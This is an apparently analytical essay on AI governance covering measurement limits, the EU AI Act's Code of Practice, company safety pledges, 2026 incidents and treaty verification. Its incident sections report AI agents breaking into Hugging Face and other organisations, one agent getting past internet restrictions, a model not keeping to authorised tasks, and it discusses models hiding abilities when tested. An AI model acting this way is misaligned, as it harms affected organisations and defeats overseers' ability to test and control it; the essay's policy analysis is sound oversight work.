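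Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, weakens low capability scores as evidence more than high ones. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test. A model that fails may lack the ability or may not have used it. Testing therefore gives stronger support to a rule that imposes duties when a model succeeds than to one that allows release when a model fails.

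### From ability to harm

Even a perfect measure of a model's ability would not give the probability of harm, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether its safeguards stop them, and whether they can do the parts of the job that the model can't.

AI models had outscored experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models helped beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged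 the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

This does not show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps monitored. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have done anything from cutting beginners' chances by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

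If a treaty prohibited any model that doubled a beginner's chance of success, the largest trial of its kind would therefore not clearly show whether a model was prohibited. With a success rate of 6.6% in the internet group, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. By the time they finished, the models would be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the eight weeks of this trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as an estimate of the worst case, and the findings are even less informative about models released in late 2026.

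Even a precise figure for how much the model helps attackers wouldn't give the chance of a successful attack, because that also depends on how many groups try, which testing the model can't reveal. Suppose the model's help raises each hostile group's yearly chance of success from 1% to 1.4%. If ten groups try, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10% to 13%. If a hundred try, it rises from 63% to 76%. In this example, the number of groups affects the risk more than the model's help does.

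Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that regulating drugs is easier than regulating frontier AI. Drug regulators know many of the ways a medicine can hurt people, such as liver damage, and these harms are often common enough in trials to detect with ordinary statistics. They can also see which company is testing which molecule. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a simple copy of this system would work poorly for frontier AI, partly because its possible harms are so uncertain.

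The American government had this difficulty in June, when it cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models and the company shut them down for everyone. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the weakness that apparently prompted the order was also present in less capable models that had been on the market since October 2025. Bailey supports a proposal by Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google to score AI risks much as security experts score software flaws, and wants each level of severity to lead to a set response. This would make decisions more consistent, but officials could agree that a model deserved eight out of ten without knowing whether that meant a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of disaster.

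### Trials need measurements too

These measurement problems also weaken the experimentalist method, even if experimentalists might cite them as a reason to put off numerical limits, because the method depends on reviewers who can tell which trial worked better. Suppose Singapore makes developers train their models to refuse hacking requests, while Britain makes them monitor customers for suspicious behaviour. If neither country suffers a major attack in the next year, the reviewers learn almost nothing about either remedy. They could compare test scores instead, but if each score could be wrong by a factor of two, they probably wouldn't notice if a remedy made attacks a third less likely to succeed.

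AI reviewers also often can't see the same evidence, whereas Irish farmers can look at the same stream. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its progress was very roughly twice as fast as before, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

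People outside Anthropic can't check the conclusion that AI progress is accelerating, because it depends on data about the company's unreleased models, and the public evidence may support a different one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace.

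Experimentalists can reply that a comparison doesn't need a perfect scale. If testers give two models the same flawed test, the flaw affects both, and the ranking may still be right. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start in Zero Energy as the Astra models, the set-up error can't explain why it failed and they succeeded. The error also supports the case for trials, since the British institute found it, published it and plans to test models from both inside and outside the network. Negotiators writing a 40-hour limit in 2024 would probably not have thought to include a rule on cheating. Hong and colleagues draw the experimentalist conclusion from their own results, writing that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models."

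Advocates of early limits can reasonably reply that if nobody can measure the danger precisely, limits should include a margin of safety, as bridge designs do when engineers can't calculate exactly how much weight a bridge will bear. METR's usual scoring put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, with an interval that reached 40. A treaty meant to make fairly sure that horizons stayed below 40 hours would therefore have had to stop models at about 11. This would block many harmless models, but advocates would accept that if the alternative might be irreversible. They can also argue that experimentalists are waiting for tests that may never be good enough. The British institute's hardest test took five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it in all 12 attempts.

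### Rules that need less measurement

Some rules depend much less on any of these measurements.

| Rule | What an inspector has to establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI may order a nuclear launch | Who or what can give the order | Military secrecy |
| Developers must test models before release and hand over the logs | Whether they did so | Poor or selective tests |
| No training above a set number of operations | How many operations the developer used | Loose connection to harm |
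| No release of models with a horizon above 40 hours | What the model can do | Scoring, harness and evaluation awareness |
| A yearly chance of catastrophe below one in a thousand | How likely the catastrophe is | No reliable method |

States could adopt the first two rules before they agree on how dangerous any model is. To ban an act, they need to define it and have a way to detect it. The oil-discharge limits show that a clear definition does little good if violations are rarely detectable. By the time an investigator can establish that a model has copied itself onto other people's servers, it may also be too late to stop the model, so enforcing that red line usually means testing models beforehand.

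Procedural duties restrain developers only if some result leads to a consequence, but that result needn't be a precise score. The parties could agree that if a model takes over a specified network even once, its developer must withhold it until the parties have reviewed the logs. Testers would need only one clear success, not an estimate of a success rate or time horizon. A model that hid its ability could still pass, so the parties would have to treat a pass as permission to continue under supervision rather than as proof of safety.

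Supporters of fixed targets and experimentalists have much less to disagree about with rules such as a duty to test models and share the results. This duty can be binding from the start, and it gives experimentalists the data they need for comparison. The parties can use numerical thresholds to set which models it covers, and can revise the thresholds without changing the duty itself.

Testing finished models doesn't help much if the danger arises during training. People who think a single training run could cause an irreversible disaster have good reason to support a compute ceiling, even though compute is a poor measure of danger, while those who think such a disaster very unlikely have much less reason to accept one. Better measurement of existing models may not reduce this disagreement.

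## Whether mistakes can be corrected in time

How long a bad rule would stay in force matters even if a catastrophic training run is very unlikely. If regulators take four years to notice that a test is too easy and replace it, several generations of models will have passed it by then.

### Twelve doublings between reviews

Recent, rough estimates suggest that the length of task AI models can complete, called their time horizon, doubles about every four months. If reviews come every *t* months and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows between reviews by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). The table uses a *d* of four and a *d* of seven, which is roughly the pace METR found for 2019 to 2025.

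| Time between reviews | What the EU reviews this often | Growth if *d* = 4 | Growth if *d* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Nothing on a fixed schedule | 2.8-fold (1.5 doublings) | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | List of banned uses, companies' own safety frameworks | 8-fold (3 doublings) | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | Code of Practice | 64-fold (6 doublings) | 11-fold |
| 4 years | The AI Act as a whole | 4,096-fold (12 doublings) | 116-fold |

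The bottom row depends most on the pace staying constant. If a model can do 12-hour tasks today, after twelve doublings it could do tasks of about 49,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that far, and a small change in *d* changes the result greatly.

The calculation also assumes that, as AI becomes able to do longer tasks, every rule goes out of date at the same rate. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would need no revision after twelve doublings in task length, and a duty to hand over test logs would need little. But a limit on break-ins per 50 attempts could become useless within a year.

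Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody acts between reviews. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, two years after the Act became law, without waiting for a scheduled review. The first report on the whole Act is due only in August 2029, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*, the review clause as it stood in April 2026. On the other hand, after a review, the European Parliament and national governments would still have to agree on an amendment, and companies would need time to comply.

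The same problem applies equally to treaties. The Kyoto Protocol took just over seven years to enter into force, which is long enough for 21 doublings, or a two-million-fold increase. The adjustment that ended CFC production took effect in just over eight months, or two doublings. If the UN finished a framework within the year Guterres asked for, models would have improved 8-fold in the meantime, as much as they would between yearly reviews. By this arithmetic, fast procedures are better than slow ones, whether states start with a treaty or with trials.

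Advocates of a training ceiling can reasonably reply that, once in force, it would slow the doublings and give its members more time to correct it, while a rule that only requires tests would leave the pace unchanged. But a ceiling can't provide that extra time while diplomats are still negotiating it.

### The EU's code and its changelog

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model may pose systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Act is vague about how to do any of this.

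The usual European standards bodies would have needed years to fill in the details. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, instead appointed 13 independent experts to write a Code of Practice. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025), a paper by an AI Office official, reports that over 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups commented on four versions in eleven months. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some campaigners complained that American companies had privileged access, while others found the drafting too fast and technical to follow.

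Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed all of it, and Meta refused to sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is close to an experimentalist design. Each company writes its own safety framework and decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that one of its models is unsafe. An incident involving another company's similar model also counts, so one developer's failure should lead its rivals to check their own frameworks. The company must log every change and give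 the AI Office the new version within five business days.

The Code also requires these frameworks to be at least "state-of-the-art." If one developer finds a better safeguard, its rivals may have to match it, even without an amendment to the Code. This could tighten the rules faster than any scheduled review.

But it works only if somebody compares the frameworks. Companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and CSET thinks this significantly limits outside scrutiny. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar weakness in the Act as a whole. The "bathtub" is a sociologist's diagram in which rules flow down from lawmakers to developers, and evidence should flow back up. The Act contains many provisions for learning, but Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that it lacks a clear technical basis for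 collecting that evidence on a large scale. If a developer discovers that a required test is useless, the Commission may never hear about it.

Companies also choose their own level of acceptable risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) contrasts this with American aviation, where the regulator allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It concedes that regulators don't yet know enough to set comparable numbers for every AI risk. Fixing the levels in advance at least makes it harder for a company to raise them just before a release, when it has the most to gain from doing so.

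The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the law firm BCLP. Prović wanted a formal process with regular, predictable updates, and identified the threshold of 10²⁵ operations as a number that may soon need updating. The Code's drafters expected the strictest rules to cover 5 to 15 companies at a time, but the threshold already covered about 33 models in July 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one company can have several models. The Commission can change the threshold without rewriting the Act.

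### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its main powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Brussels Times reports that 60 independent experts support the office.

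In the year before the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, supervision had been "very cooperative", according to Mätzler, who represents AI companies. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Some of the requests asked about safety, outside testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required training-data summaries.

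This is quick for a regulator, though the duties had already applied for over a year, or about three doublings. Companies also have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act, and many of those models will probably be off the market by then.

The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, which were due to apply in August 2026. The July amendments moved most of them to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and toys to August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

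These are good reasons not to enforce a rule that nobody knows how to follow, but they aren't evidence that the rule was too strict. No regulator had found that AI hiring tools were safer than expected. The EU delayed the rule before it could produce any results, so experimentalists can hardly count the delay as a lesson from a trial.

The same amendments tightened the Act elsewhere. From 2 December 2026 they ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The clearest evidence of harm behind any of the amendments was for one of these bans. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January the EU had opened an investigation into X over manipulated sexual images connected with its Grok tool. The amendments also let the AI Office inspect companies and fine them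 repeatedly until they comply.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more dangerous model. It dropped that promise in a new version of its safety policy, effective from 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

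The reason was competition, which is also why advocates of binding limits want a treaty. Anthropic had learned something about how other companies' behaviour would affect its promise in practice. This did not show that the dangers were smaller or the safeguards better.

The new policy required more disclosure, including published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Readers could learn more about the risks but had less assurance that the company would stop because of them. The EU's Code would not have prevented such a change. A signatory must still meet its duties under the AI Act and tell the AI Office how and why it rewrote its framework, but it doesn't need the office's permission first.

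Six months later, Anthropic paused riskier training environments for several weeks after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had withdrawn its general promise to stop before a failure happened, but it was evidently still willing to stop some activities in response to one.

### American rules without a record

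New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The legislature's original version, passed in June 2025, would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final law omits the prohibition and caps fines at $3 million.

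The revision was a political compromise that made the law much weaker before any state had tested the stricter version. The governor wanted the law to resemble California's more closely, which may save companies from having to follow two sets of rules.

Illinois has chosen audits, which can show whether a developer followed its own safety plan. A regulator can't tell that from reading the published plan. But an audit won't reveal that the plan itself is too weak unless the auditor can also criticise it. Neither state's law has yet produced a record that other governments could learn from.

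At the federal level, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as self-policing. The accord's main limitation is that it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

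With the accord, the federal government still asked more of the companies than it had before. Two weeks earlier Trump had rejected new guardrails for AI, so the incidents of that summer may have changed his mind, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. An auditor could be useful if the companies publish the findings. If they don't, other developers will have nothing to learn from, and voters won't know whether the accord has changed anything.

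### When agents left the test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that can take a series of actions, such as running programs, without asking a person each time. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI hadn't intended the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly.

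| What happened | When people found out | What the developer stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations, starting in April | Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July | Outside cyber tests, and riskier training for several weeks |
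| An OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during training on 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September | The training run, then all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models |

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations the same day, which revealed that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Outside groups were able to study the failure and publish enough for other developers to learn from it. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in.

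The Anthropic breaches became public three to four months after the first one, or nearly one doubling time. The dates don't show how long Anthropic had known. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for AI, said in November that companies had reported incidents to the Commission but that it still lacked an overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

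One weakness of the Code's reporting deadlines is that they run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then has five days to report a serious cyber breach, or two if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. If an agent broke into a hospital on 1 March and its developer noticed on 1 June, a report on 6 June would be on time, 97 days after the break-in. A stricter deadline wouldn't help much in that case, because the developer would need better monitoring to notice the break-in sooner.

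The pauses were short compared with the pace of development. The first lasted two weeks, about an eighth of a doubling, so even if it had stopped all progress, models would have ended up only about 8% less advanced than otherwise. How OpenAI used the time matters more. It had strengthened its controls by September, but another agent got past its restrictions. Within days, OpenAI stopped far more of its work. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

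The summer's fixes didn't prevent a similar failure, but the company responded more quickly and strictly the second time. Two failures aren't enough to show a trend in either direction.

### Which rules changed

The companies changed their practices first. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, and in September both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These changes tightened the rules in response to real failures, much as experimentalists would hope, but they are still promises that the companies can withdraw, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

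Binding public rules moved much more slowly. The July 2025 AI Frontiers article warned that the Code didn't cover models that companies use only internally, even though these models are an important source of loss-of-control risk. Almost exactly a year later, the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing. Five months after that, officials and lawyers were still arguing over whether the AI Act applied.

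The Act exempts some research. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered these incidents at all. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said in December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly for failing to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

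The Commission was at least asking useful questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. If the Commission finds that the Act applies, it could correct the problem through enforcement without waiting for an amendment, but if the Act doesn't apply, the gap could last for years.

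### Learning from errors that people survive

Experimentalists can make a strong case from the summer of 2026. Developers lost control of agents that attacked other organisations, but those organisations survived. Within about three months, investigators had worked out much of what had happened, and the companies had stopped training, delayed a model and accepted more outside scrutiny, a faster response than any treaty on frontier AI has produced.

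The incidents also revealed a danger that an early target could easily have missed. The agents got out during testing, but the 2029 limit on hacking models covers only their release, so developers could still have tested them. Negotiators who had agreed on that limit in 2025 would probably have felt safer than they were. After the summer, they would know to include rules for testing and training.

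A low enough ceiling on training compute, by contrast, would have kept these models from existing, but it would also have prevented every other use of them. Experimentalists can reasonably say that this is a great deal to give up to prevent several break-ins that killed no one.

Advocates of early limits can accept every fact in that account and still reject the conclusion. Everyone survived these errors, but that is weak evidence about the next one. If we count six break-ins and escapes, four involving Anthropic's models and two involving OpenAI's, and treat them as independent, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the six was irreversible even if 39% of such incidents were. So the record alone can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that more than a third of such incidents would be irreversible. Nobody thinks the true share is that high, but people who think it is tiny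 must be relying on other evidence, such as how limited today's agents are.

Showing with the same confidence that the share is below 1% would take about 300 incidents, none of them irreversible. Nobody would cause those incidents deliberately, and by the time enough had occurred, the agents would be so much more capable that investigators could learn little about the later incidents from the early ones.

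Correcting mistakes in time depends on people learning faster than the danger grows. Suppose the chance of an irreversible error is 0.1% this year. If better rules and safeguards halve it each year, the chance of ever suffering one is below 0.2%, and trial and error looks sensible. If growing capabilities double it each year despite those safeguards, the chance over seven years is about 12%. Both cases start with the same risk and could produce the same harmless incidents in the first year.

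### Evidence that would separate the two

Some evidence could help distinguish these cases before an irreversible error occurs. Developers could publish how long each incident went unnoticed and whether their own staff or an outsider found it. If the delay fell from weeks to minutes as agents became more capable, experimentalists would have good evidence that learning was keeping up. In July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If victims kept finding out first, or if developers confirmed that new models were harder to monitor, the case for a limit would be stronger.

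A count of repeated failures would also help if it were adjusted for how much people used the agents. Ten escapes in a million test runs would be an improvement on five in 100,000, even though the total had doubled. Testers would have to check whether a fix that worked on one model still worked on its more capable successor.

Regulators could also look for warning signs. If agents usually attempted something minor several times before they managed something serious, regulators would have time to respond. Waiting for experience would be much more dangerous if the first known case of a new kind of failure was already severe. Companies should therefore report failed attempts. The Code already treats these as a reason to reassess a framework when they suggest that a model is unsafe.

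They can also test whether they could stop an agent that had escaped. Staff could let an agent spread through a sealed copy of a company network, without telling it that this was a test, and then try to find and shut down every copy. If they could do this reliably with each new model, many escapes could still be corrected. If copies kept running after the staff thought they had stopped them all, regulators would have strong grounds to set a limit before a similar escape happened outside the laboratory.

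## Whether states would join, check one another and enforce

A strong case for a limit would not be enough to make states accept one. In the autumn of 2026 governments issued three joint declarations on AI, and the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at two summits. Neither the declarations nor the summits produced a limit on what a company may train or release.

| Agreement or body | Who joined | Who stayed out | Does it bind? | Number or date |
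|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | US, China, Britain and France, at the launch | No | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine countries, plus OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others | US, China, Google, Meta | No | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, 15 November | US and nine partners | China | No | No limit on models |
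| US–China understandings, September and November | US and China | Everyone else | No | A date for more talks |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | All UN members can take part | US objected to the panel | No | Regular reports and meetings |

### What the leaders signed

In September, the President of the Republic of Finland published a call from leaders for UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with the Finnish president, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). The next day President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

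The Paris Call is more specific about testing. Its signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and keep a public repository of testing methods. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments. A day later, Government.nl listed nine, after Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom joined. According to Stanciuc, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign.

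The published versions also differ by one important word. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the matters that need immediate results, but the Canadian text omits it, perhaps only because of a late edit. Even the versions that include the word don't explain how one government would check another.

The United States did sign the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns the supply of AI. The signatories set out a "common understanding" of the technology and infrastructure they want to protect and resolve to set up working groups, according to the text reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They plan to cooperate against theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for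 AI. A Chinese spokesperson responded that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

In September the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but it was not yet working in mid-November. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in or a market crash.

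The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Biden and Xi made a similar statement in 2024, but only about nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general statement by Xi that AI must always remain under human control.

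This is the closest the two leading AI powers have come to agreeing on a red line, but "major" is open to wide interpretation. On the same day, Trump told the other APEC leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) summarises its points on nuclear weapons, UN reform and energy, and mentions none on AI.

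The UN bodies are meant to study and discuss AI. The General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, and approved the panel's 40 members the following February over American objections. The panel published a brief on the loss of human control on the day of the Finnish and Norwegian call, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel could eventually do for AI what the ozone treaty's experts did for CFCs, but those experts reported to governments that had already agreed to a limit.

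### Agreements before anyone feels the need

Leicht argues that agreements designed before governments feel a need for them are almost certain to fail. The United States can regulate most leading developers through its own laws, so it has little reason to ask other countries for help. Checking compliance would require the US and China to expose secrets that they increasingly guard. Smaller countries have little to offer in return, and the great powers may suspect them of using safety as a pretext to catch up.

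Leicht also thinks that governments' views of AI change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Suppose officials from labour ministries spend two years negotiating a treaty about jobs, and by the end their presidents care mainly about cyber attacks. The presidents will have little use for the officials' compromises. Leicht says this nearly happened to the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about products and almost failed once AI became politically important.

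He therefore expects governments to make narrow agreements in a hurry after something goes wrong. The US–China incident channel fits this prediction fairly well, since the presidents agreed on it two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, though they may have been moving toward it before the attack. His claim that smaller countries neither know nor care much about AI has held up less well, since twenty of them signed the September call, though they still lack the leverage he says they need.

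Advocates of early limits can accept much of Leicht's argument. It concerns what governments will sign, and a campaign for red lines is an attempt to change that. Leicht also admits that waiting until everybody understands AI could mean acting far too late, which is the advocates' main fear.

### Five months after Chernobyl

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper for the British research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argue that lasting international rules usually follow crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III banking rules, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led governments to strengthen their cyber authorities. In a crisis, leaders have less time to delay, and blocking an agreement does a country more political damage. Wilkinson and colleagues don't claim the resulting rules will be good, and they treat the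 disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

Their cases can't show how often crises lead to rules, because they leave out the crises that led to nothing. The break-ins of summer 2026, a small crisis, have so far produced declarations, promises by companies and a channel that was slow to start working.

Even if a crisis determines when governments act, what they agree on may depend on the texts and institutions they already have. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor explosion on 26 April 1986, governments had adopted two treaties, one requiring countries to warn each other of nuclear accidents and the other on emergency help. They could move this fast because the IAEA already existed and had recently published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. The treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations followed only in 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

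States were therefore willing to promise warnings long before they would accept outside rules on how to run a reactor. The AI agreements of 2026 are following a similar order, starting with incident channels and shared test results. If a frontier model caused a disaster next year, governments could probably make these arrangements binding quickly, but they would find it much harder to agree on a limit that nobody had drafted or tested.

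Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare treaty texts with red lines in advance, and to give AI safety institutes formal powers for a crisis. Leicht adds that the texts should be short and separable, so that exhausted leaders at a 2 a.m. meeting can adopt one part without the rest. As a whole, the MIRI draft would fit this approach poorly, because it needs a new council, a technical body and a large team of inspectors. But leaders could adopt its register of large chip clusters on its own.

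Drafting rules in advance for a crisis suits both sides of the debate over which approach should come first. Advocates of early limits can write the limit, and experimentalists can supply a test that has already been through several rounds. But leaders might adopt whatever addresses the latest accident. After an AI-enabled blackout, they would want a rule on cyber attacks, and a carefully prepared text on biological weapons might go unused.

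### Twenty thousand missing chips

If the United States and China agreed to the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors could count chips, visit data centres and test finished models.

They would count chips by comparing factory and customs records with what each data centre declared. If a country owned the equivalent of a million H100s and the count missed 2% of them, 20,000 chips would be unaccounted for. Running at 40% of full speed, as in the earlier calculation, those chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours and 10²⁶ in 145 days. A low ceiling is therefore much harder to enforce by counting chips than a high one.

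The count is easiest for new chips, because few factories make them, and hardest for chips that have already changed hands. The count doesn't show who is using a chip. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, which is why the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November. Another difficulty, Leicht points out, is that an honest Chinese declaration would have to include any smuggled chips. An amnesty might help, but Washington would have to forgive breaches of its own export controls. Customs and sales records exist, but neither government has a complete register of the other's AI chips.

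Inspecting data centres would fill some of these gaps. With cooling, 20,000 H100s draw nearly 30 megawatts, so satellites have a good chance of spotting the power lines and cooling equipment. Twenty separate buildings with 1,000 chips each would look much more ordinary. Inspectors inside a declared site can count the racks and measure the electricity, but training a new model and answering customers' questions could produce similar readings.

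To tell the difference, inspectors could rerun random samples of the work in the owner's logs. If 5% of the logged work was false, 60 samples would have about a 95% chance of including some of it. Reruns wouldn't reveal work the owner had left out of the logs, so inspectors would also have to account for the time of every chip. And they would need the code, the training data and copies of the unfinished model, which the owner wants to hide. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. Researchers have proposed sealed machines that would do the check and report only whether the work passed, but these are at an early stage, while satellite images and power meters are ready to use.

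On-site evaluation means testing a model on the developer's own computers, so inspectors never take a copy away. They could find out whether the model can break into a network, which they couldn't learn by counting chips or metering power. They would also have to make sure that the developer hadn't given them a weaker model. One solution is to record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the model's internal values. Changing any value changes the code, so inspectors can later check that the model in use is the one they tested. But they can't fingerprint a model they don't know about, and a model that detects the test may still perform below its ability.

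Of the three methods, this one is the most mature among parties that trust each other, but rivals have barely begun to use it. METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and even then the company redacted much of the most useful evidence. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices" for testing models before release, which would involve far less access than letting Chinese testers into OpenAI.

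Even together, the three methods would miss an undeclared site running undeclared chips, the same gap nuclear inspectors had in Iraq. They also could not verify the understanding on military operations. To find out whether a person or a program gave an order, inspectors would need access to command systems that neither army is likely to open.

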